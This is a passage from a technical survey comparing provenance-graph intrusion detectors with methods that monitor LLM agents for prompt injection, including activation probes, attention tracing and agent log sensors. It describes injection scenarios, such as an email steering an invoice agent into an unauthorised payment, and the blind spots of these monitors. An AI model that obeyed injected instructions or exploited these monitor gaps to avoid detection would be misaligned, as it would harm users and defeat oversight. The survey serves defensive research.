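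Network connections require a similar choice of identifier. When Xiao and colleagues identified them by destination address alone, the graph had 4,463 nodes. When they included port numbers, the graph of the same data had 24,623. They usually used the domain name if the log had one, because domain names change less than addresses and ports do.

These rules can determine whether a detector works. On one data set, the AUROC of the detector Magic ranged from about 0.53, close to guessing, to 0.81 depending only on the identification rule. The AUROCs of NodLink and Orthrus varied by less than 10%. Magic learns a list of numbers for each node and measures how far that list is from those of normal nodes, much like the distance methods for activations. It ignores names and relies on the types of neighbouring nodes and edges. Merging or splitting nodes changes most of this information, which probably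 explains why Magic was so sensitive to the rule. The data came from a single staged attack on a Windows test machine, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

The behaviour to expect from a node also depends on its identity. Yan and colleagues point out that `cat`, which prints files, and `nginx`, a web server, are both processes but do very different things. If a detector records only that a node is a process, its model of normal behaviour for that node will be vague. ProvAgent learns more specific profiles, based on process names, file paths and ports, and flags an entity whose behaviour looks more like that of a different identity.

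But an attacker can choose a program's name. The attackers in Xiao and colleagues' study disguised a cryptocurrency miner as a legitimate database command. Checking a program's behaviour against its claimed identity makes this kind of disguise harder, because the program also has to act like the one it imitates. The check does not help if the detector learned the profile after the attacker arrived.

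### Adding application logs and user actions

Even a perfect record of system calls lacks some facts that an investigator wants. Hassan and colleagues give the examples of email addresses and the HTTP response codes that tell a browser whether its request succeeded. The kernel handles an email as bytes and has no separate field for the sender.

Other gaps depend on where events are recorded. Inam and colleagues explain that a recorder attached to the kernel's security checks can follow activity from early in the computer's start-up, but cannot reliably record failed attempts to open a file, because the kernel may reject an attempt before it reaches the recorder. Linux Audit can log failures, but starts later. If an event is missing from the graph, that is therefore weak evidence that nobody attempted it.

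OmegaLog fills some of these gaps with the messages that applications write to their own logs. It first analyses an application's compiled code to find where it writes log messages and how they fit into the application's behaviour. While the application runs, OmegaLog intercepts the messages and attaches them to the system events in the graph.

A mail server may handle hundreds of messages in one process. System events show that the server received data and saved attachments, but not which attachment came with which message. The server's own log has an entry for each delivery, written at regular points in the work, so the entries mark where one delivery ends and the next begins. Joining the two records removes false links between messages and attachments and adds the senders' addresses. *OmegaLog* does this without training runs or help from the program's developers, and it increases running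 time by 12% on average.

Inam and colleagues note that a program's ordinary logs are often enough to infer the units of work. This is useful for browsers and office software, which their owners may be unable or unwilling to modify. Application logs can also connect events that the kernel records as unrelated, such as a page visit and a download that another process handles.

With desktop programs, a different ambiguity is that the same file operation may follow a user's click or happen automatically. A system called UIScope matches system calls with individual interface elements, such as buttons and windows, and with the user's actions on them. In the example, this should help an analyst tell whether the user chose to save `update` or the page started the download without a click, but not whether the user understood what the file was.

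The detail added from application logs is less trustworthy than the system events. In Inam and colleagues' comparison, recording at application level gives the most insight into what events mean, but it is neither complete nor protected against tampering. An intruder who controls the browser can falsify its log, while the kernel continues to record the files the browser writes. A joined graph should therefore record the source of each piece of information. An agent's client log is an application log. It can show that a network connection was a payment to a particular account, for example, but someone who takes over the client can alter it.

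### How Kairos finds unusual events

Some detectors match written rules against the finished graph. Kairos instead learns to predict the type of each new event, such as "read" or "send", from the two nodes involved and their recent history. Cheng and colleagues trained it only on normal activity, so events that it predicts badly are likely to be unusual.

Kairos first turns names into numbers. It splits a path such as `/home/admin/clean` into `/home`, `/home/admin` and the full path, uses a fixed formula to convert each piece into a list of 16 numbers, and adds the lists together. Two files in the same directory share most of their pieces, so their summed lists are similar. Kairos handles network addresses the same way, starting with the first number of the address.

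An attacker who injects code into a trusted process leaves its name unchanged, so Kairos keeps a state for each node as well as its name. The state is a list of 100 numbers that summarises the node's past events. It starts at zero, and a small neural network updates it whenever the node takes part in an event.

When a new event arrives, a graph neural network combines the states of its two nodes with those of a sample of their neighbours. A graph neural network is one that computes each node's representation partly from the nodes connected to it. Kairos leaves the new event itself out of this calculation, since including it would give away the answer. From the result, another network computes a probability for each of the nine event types. The prediction error is

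error = −ln(probability of the type that occurred)

An event has an error of 0.11 if its type had a probability of 0.9, and 3.91 if the probability was 0.02. The first six events of the example might look like this, with invented probabilities.

| Event | Probability of the actual type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The browser receives data from 203.0.113.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The browser writes `update` | 0.60 | 0.51 |
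| The shell starts process 530 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Process 530 executes `update` | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Process 530 reads the password file | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Process 530 sends data to 198.51.100.7 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The error measures suspicion only indirectly. It reflects how surprising the type of an event is, given the two nodes, and not how surprising it is that the two nodes interact at all. An event between a process and a socket can only be a send or a receive. If the network gives each a probability of one half, the error is just 0.69, however strange the address. The last event in the table has a high error because the network strongly predicted a receive. An attack whose event types are easy to predict could therefore go unnoticed.

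### From event scores to alarms

An analyst wants a short list of suspicious processes and files rather than a score for each of millions of events. *Orthrus*, a later detector (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025), uses the same prediction task as Kairos and scores events in much the same way. To produce the list, it gives each node the highest error among its events. In the example, process 530 and the address 198.51.100.7 both score 3.91, the password file 1.61, `update` 1.20, the browser 0.51 and the shell 0.22.

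Orthrus sets the threshold at the highest score in a separate period of normal activity. If that score was 3.0, Orthrus flags process 530 and the address. When many nodes exceed the threshold, Orthrus splits them into two groups by score and reports only the more abnormal group.

The browser and the downloaded file score below the threshold even though the attack came through them. To recover them, Orthrus traces outward from the flagged nodes to possible entry and exit points and keeps the path it scores as most critical. The detector therefore needs to find only one good starting point, and the recorded links can supply much of the rest. This gives it a considerable advantage over a detector that examines each event alone and has to recognise every step.

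Kairos combines scores over time instead. It divides events into windows of 15 minutes and looks for nodes that meet two conditions. At least one of the node's events must have an error more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average, and the node must be rare in normal activity. The measure of rarity is

rarity = ln(N / (Nᵥ + 1))

where N is the number of windows and Nᵥ is the number that contain the node. With 1,000 windows, a node that has never appeared before has a rarity of 6.9, and one that appeared in 499 of them has a rarity of 0.69. This keeps common programs that occasionally do something odd from causing alarms.

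Kairos puts windows that share a suspicious node in the same queue, even if they are days apart. Each window's score is the average of its high errors, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores, so three windows that each score 2 give a queue score of 8. Kairos raises an alarm when a queue's score exceeds a threshold set using normal data.

Multiplying the window scores together helps catch patient attackers, who do a little at a time and may never trigger an alarm in any single window. But the product grows with every window that scores above 1, so an unusual but harmless program that runs day after day could also accumulate a high score.

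### Velox and the case for a simpler detector

Kairos and Orthrus both use graph neural networks, which take a lot of time and memory on millions of events. Velox omits the graph neural network, uses no information from neighbouring nodes and stores no history. It applies word2vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that occur near it, to file paths, command lines and network addresses. A linear encoder, which only multiplies and adds, processes the lists for the two ends of an event, and a small network then predicts the event's type. The score and threshold work as in Orthrus.

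Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that Velox detected attacks as well as Orthrus while using far fewer resources. They had not expected names and addresses to be enough to detect attacks. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) concluded that most existing systems were more complex than necessary. Warrender and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about models of system calls.

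However, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, discovered that Velox received more information than its designers intended. Velox processes events in batches, and a node may appear in the same batch both as a source and as a destination. The code added the features of both roles together but divided only by the number of times the node was a destination. For a node with features *x* that was a destination *d* times, the encoder received

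(x + d·x) / d = (1 + 1/d) · x

A feature of 1.0 therefore became 2.0 for a node that was a destination once and 1.5 for one that was a destination twice. The encoder was meant to use only fixed attributes, but these numbers also depended on how many events led to the node, which is information about the graph.

Moon and colleagues corrected the code and retrained the detector on data from two machines. Detection became worse on both machines when the only feature was node type (process, file or connection). With word2vec features, it became worse on one machine and the effect on the other was unclear. A corrected version that used hashed file paths was still competitive on one of the machines. So a detector can do well on these data without a graph neural network, but the evidence that names and other fixed attributes are sufficient is weaker than it first appeared.

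Whether a detector scores entities (nodes) or events (edges) may also matter. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) compared three detectors that focus on nodes, including Magic and NodLink, with Kairos, Orthrus and Velox, which focus on edges. It argues that each approach emphasises different aspects of an attack, so each can miss things or raise false alarms that the other would not.

Velox drops the graph neural network but still depends on the graph. Each event it scores already combines a process, an object and an operation, and analysts need the recorded links to trace an attack from whatever it flags. These systems are all designed to join the traces first, using shared entities and recorded causal links, and then run the detector on the result. A learned detector may still work when some joins are wrong, as Orthrus did when Xiao and colleagues changed the identification rule, but it cannot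 recover a link that nobody recorded. To build something similar for an agent, a developer needs identifiers that appear both in the client's log and inside the model, such as the number of a tool call and the positions of its tokens.

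## Combining activations, attention and agent logs

A provenance graph of the injected payment would need a path from the email to the payment call. The client's log shows that a tool returned the email and that the model later issued the payment call. It doesn't record the link between these events, because that step happened inside the model. Researchers have already used logs to build the part of such a graph that lies outside the model. Activations and attention might supply the missing link.

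### Graphs and sensors for agent logs

*AgentSight* (2025) starts from the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to match an agent's intent with the system calls that follow. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. The agent may open files, run a compiler and run tests, but the system calls alone do not show whether this work serves the request.

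*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a sensor that has run on more than 7,200 of Uber's computers. It reads the local histories that coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code keep, and rebuilds each session from the user's prompt, the agent's written reasoning, the tool calls and the software installed. If a user asks for a summary of a ticket, but the agent reads secret keys and then contacts a website, the mismatch appears in a single record. The sensor runs once an hour, so it is better suited to investigating attacks than to stopping them in progress.

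Language models then check these records for attacks. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office tasks with injections in the tool results, they caught every attack and raised three false alarms in 93 tasks. On Uber's own benchmark, they caught 67% of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, the closest equivalent of a provenance graph. One layer of the graph holds lasting components, such as models, tools and long-term memory. Another holds what happens during a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions. An analyst starts from a suspicious node, traces backward to its source and forward to its consequences, then checks whether anyone authorised the action. The analyst can also trace an instruction that the agent saved to memory in one session and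 obeyed in another. The evaluation covered four attack scenarios, so it shows that the graph can represent such attacks but not how well an analyst would find them among thousands of ordinary sessions.

*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) adds a rule for gaps in the record. The proposed system, A-IDS, compares an agent's activity with a list of expected events, such as a manager's approval before a payment. If no approval was recorded, A-IDS marks it as "unobserved" if the sensors that should have recorded it were working, and "unknown" if they were not. This is sensible because host recorders also miss some events, but the proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

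None of these designs uses activations. ADR and Agent-BOM rely on the reasoning an agent writes down, AgentSight observes the agent from outside, and Brömme deliberately restricts A-IDS to observable events. If an agent goes from the email to the payment without writing an explanation, all four have a gap between those two events.

The gap matters less when the agent's later actions reveal the attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small neural network on logged runs to mark the step where an injection entered and the steps that served the attacker. It found the exact entry step in 98.7% of attacked runs and flagged none of the 218 runs where the agent resisted an injection. However, the runs were synthetic, and a simple lookup of known identities could classify the same data with 86% accuracy, so performance on real logs may be considerably worse. DriftNet also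 gets much of its evidence from the hijacked steps, whereas an internal monitor could in principle raise an alarm before the first of them.

### Choosing a layer, a token and a summary

A model with 32 layers that reads 5,000 tokens computes 160,000 activations. A probe usually reads only one of them, or an average, so a developer has to choose which layer and tokens to use.

TaskTracker, an early and influential design, reads the last token and compares its activation at two moments. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, first gave the model only the user's task and stored the activation. They then gave it the task together with the external text, such as a search result, and stored the activation again. The probe receives the difference:

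Δ = h(task and external text) − h(task alone)

Both times, they wrapped the input in a template with an instruction for the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. This makes the model more likely to represent its current instructions at the last token. A paragraph that contains a new instruction should change this representation more than an ordinary paragraph, which should change it only a little.

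Unlike the distance methods described earlier, this method takes its baseline from each run, so the probe does not need a general description of normal activations. It still needs labelled examples to learn which changes matter. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained it on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested it on new kinds of injection, including jailbreaks and requests for code. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes at five layers. In the last column, the clean texts also contained questions, phrased as a natural part of the text rather than as requests to the model.

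| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Phi-3 3.8B | Phi-3 3.8B, questions in clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.724 | 0.618 |
| 7 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.997 | 0.577 |
| 15 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| 23 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 31 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

On the main test, the probe at layer 7 of Phi-3 looked as good as the probe at any later layer. On the harder test, it could hardly tell an instruction from a question that merely appears in the text, while the probes at later layers could. An invoice agent has to make this distinction all the time. The last layer is not always the best either. On the much larger Llama-3 70B, the AUROC peaked at 0.994 at an earlier layer and fell to 0.933 at the final one.

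The best token to probe also depends on the layer. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) used pairs of prompts with different request verbs, so that one prompt led to a tool call and the other to a written answer. The experiment copied a single activation from the first prompt into the model's run on the second to see whether the model would then make the call. This worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later ones. At layer 24, copying the last token's activation produced a tool call for every prompt in the test. A probe that reads the same one of these tokens at every layer would therefore miss the signal in some layers.

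Averaging over all tokens avoids having to choose a position, but it can dilute the signal from a single injected sentence in a long email. It can also make a probe look better than it is. In one test on AgentDojo, the averaged activation had the highest AUROC but detected no attacks at a strict threshold. A monitor can instead read the activation after each word. When Abdelnabi and colleagues did this, the distance from the user's task began to rise at the start of the injected instruction and kept rising as the model read more of it, which roughly locates the attack.

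TaskTracker's alarm can't be used to tell whether the model went on to carry out the injected task, because the distances were similar either way. In a graph of the agent's run, the probe's output could therefore be used to label an email as containing something the model treats as an instruction, but not to draw an edge from that email to the payment. Abdelnabi and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the activations capture the meaning of the tasks or something more superficial about where instructions occur.

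*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested a simpler probe, a linear classifier trained on the last token's activation at the last layer, without subtracting a baseline. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.91 after training on other AgentDojo examples, but averaged only 0.58 when it was trained on one benchmark and tested on another. This study and TaskTracker used different data, so the subtraction may not be why TaskTracker did better on new data, but TaskTracker's high scores clearly do not extend to activation probes in general.

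### Attention Tracker

Attention connects one token to another, so it seems a more natural source of edges. *Attention Tracker* (2024) uses it to detect injections through what it calls the distraction effect: when the data contain an injected instruction, some attention heads shift their weight from the user's instruction to the data. In the implementation, each head gets a focus score

focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

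where A(I) is the total weight that the last token of the prompt places on the user's instruction, and A(D) is the total it places on the data. Suppose a head gives 0.30 to the user's request and 0.10 to a harmless email. Its focus score is 0.75. If an injected sentence reverses the two weights, the score drops to 0.25.

Most heads do not react this way, so the method first selects those that do. For normal data, it combines a trivial instruction, to say a random word, with 30 random sentences. It keeps the heads whose focus scores clearly drop during an attack. The detector then averages the scores of these heads and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. *Attention Tracker* reported that the same heads work on other datasets, which would mean the detector takes almost no effort to set up.

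Kawasaki and Lee tested this on agents. They also built a variant, AttnDA, which gives every head its own weight, positive or negative, according to how well the head separates attacks from harmless cases. These are the average AUROCs over five small models:

| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, trained on the benchmark | AttnDA, synthetic training data | AttnDA, trained on the benchmark |
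|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker performed close to chance even after training on the benchmark. A likely reason is that it assumes attacks draw attention away from the user's instruction, and this assumption is wrong there. In the model examined most closely, 42% of the heads paid relatively more attention to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them.

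The AgentDojo results come from only 51 examples, and about a quarter of the heads changed direction when the researchers resampled the training data, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But AttnDA also did poorly on AgentDojo after training on any other dataset, with average AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.65. Long, structured tool results seem to involve different heads from short prompts, so a developer would need attack examples from the agent's own setting.

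### Tracing a tool call to its source

Attention Tracker scores a whole prompt. Other methods start from the model's output and look for the passages that produced it, much as an analyst traces backward from a suspicious connection.

To find the passage responsible for an output, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages the output's attention to only the *K* tokens with the highest weights in each passage, over all heads and layers. The paper identifies two problems with the more obvious approach of averaging over every token. The first is that attention concentrates on a few tokens, often punctuation, so the average over a long passage mostly reflects tokens that carry little information.

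The second problem arises when an attacker plants the same instruction several times. Attention weights add up to one, so if a head scores *m* planted tokens equally, each gets a weight of at most 1/*m*. With ten copies, each gets at most 0.1, so each looks less important than a single copy would have. AttnTrace therefore draws random subsets of the passages, computes the scores for each subset and averages them. A subset usually contains fewer copies, so each copy in it gets more weight.

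AttnTrace found 95% of the malicious passages in tests on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and 95% of the passages it identified as causing the output were malicious. An earlier method, TracLLM, scored 80% on both measures. TracLLM changes which passages the model receives and measures the effect on the probability of the output, which took more than 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. Ten seconds is fast enough to investigate an alert, but slow for checking every tool call before it runs.

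AttnLocate is designed for checking tool calls as the agent makes them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, describe three steps:

1. AttnLocate takes the attention from the tokens of the tool call to the external text, averages it over heads, and gives most weight to layers about two thirds of the way up.
2. A small neural network, trained on labelled attacks, marks the start and end of the span that guided the call.
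3. AttnLocate looks up which tool or document supplied the tokens at those positions, and a policy determines whether that source may direct this kind of action.

The third step provides the join that an agent's provenance graph needs. Token positions can serve as the shared identifier because they appear in both the client's record of who supplied each text and the attention weights. In the invoice example, AttnLocate might mark the sentence about the approved payment, map it to an email and block the call because instructions in emails are not allowed to trigger payments. The alert would include the sentence and its source, which an analyst can check without understanding attention.

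Across ten agent configurations, AttnLocate detected 93.4% of successful attacks on average, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. The researchers trained a separate detector for each combination of model and dataset. A detector trained on one model and applied to others without retraining had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.92, compared with 0.99 on its own model. The detection rate also fell with input length, from 97% for inputs of up to 256 tokens to 86% for those over 2,048, and real agents often read far more than that.

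### Attention edges and provenance edges

Researchers disagree on how directly attention shows what influenced an output. Wang and colleagues, who developed AttnTrace, treat attention weights as a noisy measure of influence that better averaging can improve. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, who developed AttnLocate, say that attention does not directly indicate influence, and use it only as input to a trained detector. The methods also differ in how they handle attention sinks, which are tokens, such as full stops, that attract a great deal of weight. AttnTrace keeps them because Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses them to collect information about the surrounding sentence. AttnLocate is trained to ignore sinks outside the guiding span. Without this training, its false positive rate on one model was 41.7% instead of 5.6%.

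An attention weight is weak evidence by itself. A head multiplies each weight by a list of numbers computed from the earlier token and adds up the results, so a large weight changes almost nothing if those numbers are close to zero. Another head may cancel what the first one adds. By the upper layers, each token's activation also contains information from the tokens before it, so a head that puts a high weight on a full stop may be using information from the preceding instruction.

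To show that part of the input or an activation influenced the output, someone has to change it and observe a different output. The experiment that copied activations between prompts did this, and TracLLM does too. Wang and colleagues also measure how often an attack still succeeds after they delete the passages AttnTrace identifies as responsible. These tests require extra runs of the model, so attention is best used to choose a short list of candidates to test.

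An edge in a host's provenance graph represents an event that the kernel recorded, such as process 530 reading the password file at 10:08. The event has a type and a time, and it either happened or did not. An attention edge is instead a weight between zero and one. Its size depends on the other tokens present, so adding an irrelevant email can lower the weight on a malicious email without reducing the malicious email's influence. The attention formula also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every earlier token has an edge to every later one. For a payment call of 50 tokens, a context of 5,000 tokens and a model with 1,024 heads, there are 256 million weights, and a developer has to choose a threshold for which ones count as edges.

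Like attention edges, provenance edges do not prove influence, which is why dependence explosion occurs. If the records are complete, a provenance graph includes every real cause along with many false ones, so an analyst can safely rule out anything that has no path to the event under investigation. A graph of strong attention edges is much smaller but may omit the real cause. Mixing the two kinds of edge in one graph without labels would be risky, since an analyst tracing backward could mistake a guess for a recorded event. A sounder design would take its fixed edges from the client's log and mark the attention edges as estimates.

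### The information ceiling

A host investigator can learn new facts by joining different records. For example, the mail server's log contains the sender's address and the kernel's log contains the files written, and neither can be worked out from the other. Activations do not add facts in this way, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows with a short proof.

Let *O* be everything the model reads, *A* an activation and *Y* the outcome to predict, such as whether the agent will obey an injection. With fixed weights, the model computes the activation from the text by a fixed calculation, A = f(O). Anyone who knows *O* can therefore work out *A*, and so

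I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much learning *A* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *O*. A perfect text monitor could also match any activation monitor, because it can compute h(f(O)) for any rule *h* that the activation monitor applies to *A*.

The proof assumes that the text monitor reads everything the model read and has unlimited skill and computing power. If the model's provider adds hidden instructions or withholds the model's reasoning, the activations can contain information that is missing from the client's log. To match the activation monitor exactly, a text monitor might also have to reproduce the model's own calculation, which a small text classifier cannot do. The model has already done that calculation, and a probe with a few thousand weights may be able to read the result. An activation monitor may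 therefore still help in practice, but only because it uses the model's calculation.

When separate recorders produce two host records, an intruder who falsifies one may leave the other intact. Activations don't offer this protection against prompt injection, because the attacker's text is one of the inputs they are computed from. An email that evades a text monitor won't necessarily evade a probe, but the two monitors' failures may not be independent.

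### The measured gain

Gao compared monitors that use text features, activations or both, each with a threshold intended to flag at most 5% of harmless cases. In the first test, the monitors had to recognise user messages about high-stakes situations. In the second, they had to predict whether a model would refuse a request. In the third, which used AgentDojo, they had to predict whether an agent that had just read an injected tool result would carry out the injection. The table gives the detection rates.

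| Test | Text features | Activations | Both | Gain from adding activations to text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 37.7% | 50.0% | 64.2% | +0.26 (0.15 to 0.43) |
| Refusals | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | +0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) |
| Injections in AgentDojo | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0) |

Only the first test shows that a combination can beat both of its parts. For refusals, the activations alone did as well as the combination, so adding the text features did not help at this threshold. The gain for refusals also shrank to +0.08 on requests that were not in the training data.

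The text monitors differed in strength. For high-stakes messages, the text features described only the wording, while in the other two tests they also included forecasts that a larger language model, Qwen-14B, made from the same text. The largest gain from adding activations, on high-stakes messages, was therefore over the weakest text monitor. Gao cautions against comparing gains across tests, but this pattern is expected given the information ceiling, because activations can add less when the text monitor already extracts more from the text.

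The AgentDojo result is weak evidence in either direction. The agent carried out the injection in only 38 cases, of which the text monitor caught two and the combination caught one. With a looser threshold, intended to flag 10% of harmless cases, both caught the same 22. The test used one layer of a single 7-billion-parameter model, so another layer or a larger model might do better. AgentDojo is the tested setting most like the invoice agent, and activations have shown no benefit there so far.

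Gao's method also differs from the provenance systems because it trains a text monitor and an activation monitor separately and then combines their scores. The provenance systems join the records first, so a detector can use the connections between them. A combined score might reflect a suspicious email and an unusual payment, but not that the payment went to the account named in the email. AttnLocate does connect attention to the log in this way. None of these studies tested a detector that joins activations, attention and logged actions before looking for attacks.

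### The cost of capture

Reading activations adds little overhead. When Gao saved one layer's activations from the 7-billion-parameter model while it ran, there was no measurable delay for a single input and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. The saved activations took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These figures exclude the probe, which normally needs little computation, and the Qwen-14B forecasts, which need a substantial amount. TaskTracker adds more overhead because its template requires two extra passes over the text, although Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the method may also work without the template.

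Saving attention takes much more memory than saving activations. In Kawasaki and Lee's test with 2,048 tokens, peak memory rose from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB when they stored attention, but only to 2.2 GB when they stored activations. The software stored a weight for every pair of tokens in every head, so the weights for an input ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much space. Both of their methods use only the weights from the last token, so software that saved only those would avoid most of this memory use. AttnLocate needs the weights from every token of the tool call, which is still a small part of the total.

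Keeping a permanent record of activations would also take a lot of storage. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes each, one token produces about 262 kB. A run of 100,000 tokens produces 26 GB, while its text takes up less than a megabyte. An operator can instead store the text and recompute the activations when a run needs investigation. This works because the model computes its activations from the text, which is also why the information ceiling holds.

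### Meaning and access

Unlike system calls, activations have no documentation an analyst could consult about an alarm. A high probe score means the current activation resembles those in one group of training examples, and researchers have found injection probes that respond to incidental features of those examples. AttnLocate is easier to use because it points to a sentence that a person can read. When a probe gives only a score, an analyst has to check the text and the actions to find out whether the alarm was justified.

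A more basic obstacle is that only whoever runs the model can read its activations, whereas any company can record system calls on its own computers. The company with the invoice agent uses a provider's model, so it would normally have only the log. AttnLocate is meant for companies that host their own models and for providers that offer monitoring as a service.

As a workaround, Wang and colleagues suggest that someone investigating a closed model's output can use an open model as a proxy, feeding it the same text and output and tracing its attention. This can help find an injected sentence, because an instruction that influences one model will often influence another. But it shows how the open model processes the text, not why the closed one acted, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular agent obeyed the injected instruction.

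A provider could instead run the monitor and return a score and the positions of any suspicious tokens with each tool call. The client could attach both to its own record of the call. The company would have to trust a score it could not check, and would need a new threshold whenever the provider changed the model. Calls without a score should count as unknown rather than harmless, as in Brömme's scheme.

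## Written rules over system events and over activations

An analyst who receives a probe score has to work out what it refers to. In host security, written rules save analysts much of this work because each alert comes with the condition that triggered it. Researchers have recently begun writing similar rules over activations.

### Why operators kept rules

Most endpoint detection products still rely on rules. According to Inam and colleagues, the rules draw partly on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. In *SLEUTH*, Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues (2018) say that false alarms have deterred companies from deploying anomaly detectors widely. But rules also produce many false alarms, so accuracy alone cannot explain why most products still use them.

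Rules have practical advantages. The following one is in the style of Sigma, an open format for rules on log events. (YARA is a similar format for patterns in files.)

```
title: Word starts a command shell
logsource:
  product: windows
  category: process_creation
detection:
  selection:
    ParentImage|endswith: '\WINWORD.EXE'
    Image|endswith:
      - '\cmd.exe'
      - '\powershell.exe'
  condition: selection
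level: high
```

`ParentImage` is the path of the program that started the new process, and `Image` is the path of the program the new process runs. The rule fires when Word starts either of two shells, so an analyst who gets the alert knows at once what to check. Another company can convert the rule file to the query language of its own logging system. If the accounts department has a macro that opens a shell, an analyst can add an exception in a few minutes, without retraining anything.

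However, this rule matches a single event, so it cannot take into account whether the document came from a colleague or a stranger. An attacker can also avoid it by having Word start another program that then opens the shell.

### SLEUTH: rules about trust

SLEUTH adds the missing context by attaching tags to the processes, files and connections in a provenance graph. A trust tag is "benign authentic", "benign" or "unknown". A confidentiality tag is "secret", "sensitive", "private" or "public". By default, an output receives the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among its inputs.

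The rules then refer to tags instead of program names. One of them is

`exec(s, o): o.ttag < benign → alert("UntrustedExec")`

which raises an alarm when a process *s* executes a file *o* of unknown origin. Three other rules cover untrusted code that changes a more trusted file, sends confidential data over the network, or makes data executable.

In the earlier example, the browser received data from an unknown address, so `update` is tagged unknown. SLEUTH raises its first alarm when process 530 executes the file. If someone has tagged the password file as secret, SLEUTH raises another alarm when the process sends data out after reading that file. It also raises an alarm when the process changes `.profile`. Unpacking or renaming `update` first would not help the attacker, because the tag follows the data.

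Each process has separate trust tags for its code and its data. A browser that has read an unknown web page holds untrusted data but still runs trusted code. With a single tag, nearly everything the browser did afterwards would look suspicious. Over 79 hours on one Linux machine, separating the tags cut data-leak alarms from 122,000 to 159. On another machine, it cut them from 62,100 to 5,300, still far too many to review one by one.

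This separation is hard to reproduce for an agent, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of token. If a developer tagged every email as unknown and used SLEUTH's default propagation, one email would make all the agent's later actions untrusted. An activation monitor such as TaskTracker might help by estimating when the model treats text as an instruction. This estimate would play roughly the same role as SLEUTH's code tag, but it could be wrong because it comes from a classifier.

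Hossain and colleagues tested SLEUTH on eight attacks that DARPA's team carried out. It correctly identified 174 of the programs, files and connections involved and missed two because nobody had listed the relevant files as sensitive.

### HOLMES: rules about campaigns

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that long attacks tend to go through the same stages. It uses seven stages: initial compromise, establishing a foothold, gaining more privileges, exploring the system, moving to other machines, completing the mission and removing traces. Each rule matches an event to a step in one of these stages.

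Most rules also have prerequisites. Starting a shell counts as establishing a foothold only if information could have flowed to it from a process that matched a rule for initial compromise. HOLMES rates this link by the minimum number of processes an attacker would have to compromise separately to control the whole path. A compromised web server and its child processes count as one. If the server writes to a log that an administrator later opens with `cat`, the number is two, because the attacker would also need a way to exploit `cat`. HOLMES ignores links whose number exceeds a chosen limit, which was three in the tests.

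Linked steps form a small graph, and HOLMES scores the whole graph:

score = S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇

Here Sᵢ is the severity of the worst step in stage *i*: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high, 10 for critical and 1 if no step matched. The weight wᵢ is (10 + i)/10, so later stages count slightly more. Applied to the earlier example, the published rules give these scores:

| Event | Step matched | Score so far |
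|---|---|---|
| The browser receives data from 203.0.113.5 | Untrusted read (stage 1, low) | 2.1 |
| Process 530 executes `update` | Untrusted file executed (stage 1, critical) | 12.6 |
| Process 530 reads the password file | Sensitive read (stage 4, medium) | 155 |
| Process 530 sends data to 198.51.100.7 | Contact with an outside server (stage 2, low) and data leak (stage 6, high) | 9,900 |

No step before the last looks decisive on its own. Browsers, for example, routinely receive data from unknown addresses. The score rises because the steps are connected and belong to different stages.

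In tests on nine attacks, the lowest score for an attack was 608 and the highest for harmless activity was 338. Milajerdi and colleagues then ran HOLMES live for two weeks with a threshold of 1,378, without knowing which attacks to expect. It detected every attack but also raised some false alarms. The earlier attack that scored 608 was incomplete and did no damage, but HOLMES would have missed it at the live threshold.

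### What rules miss and what they cost

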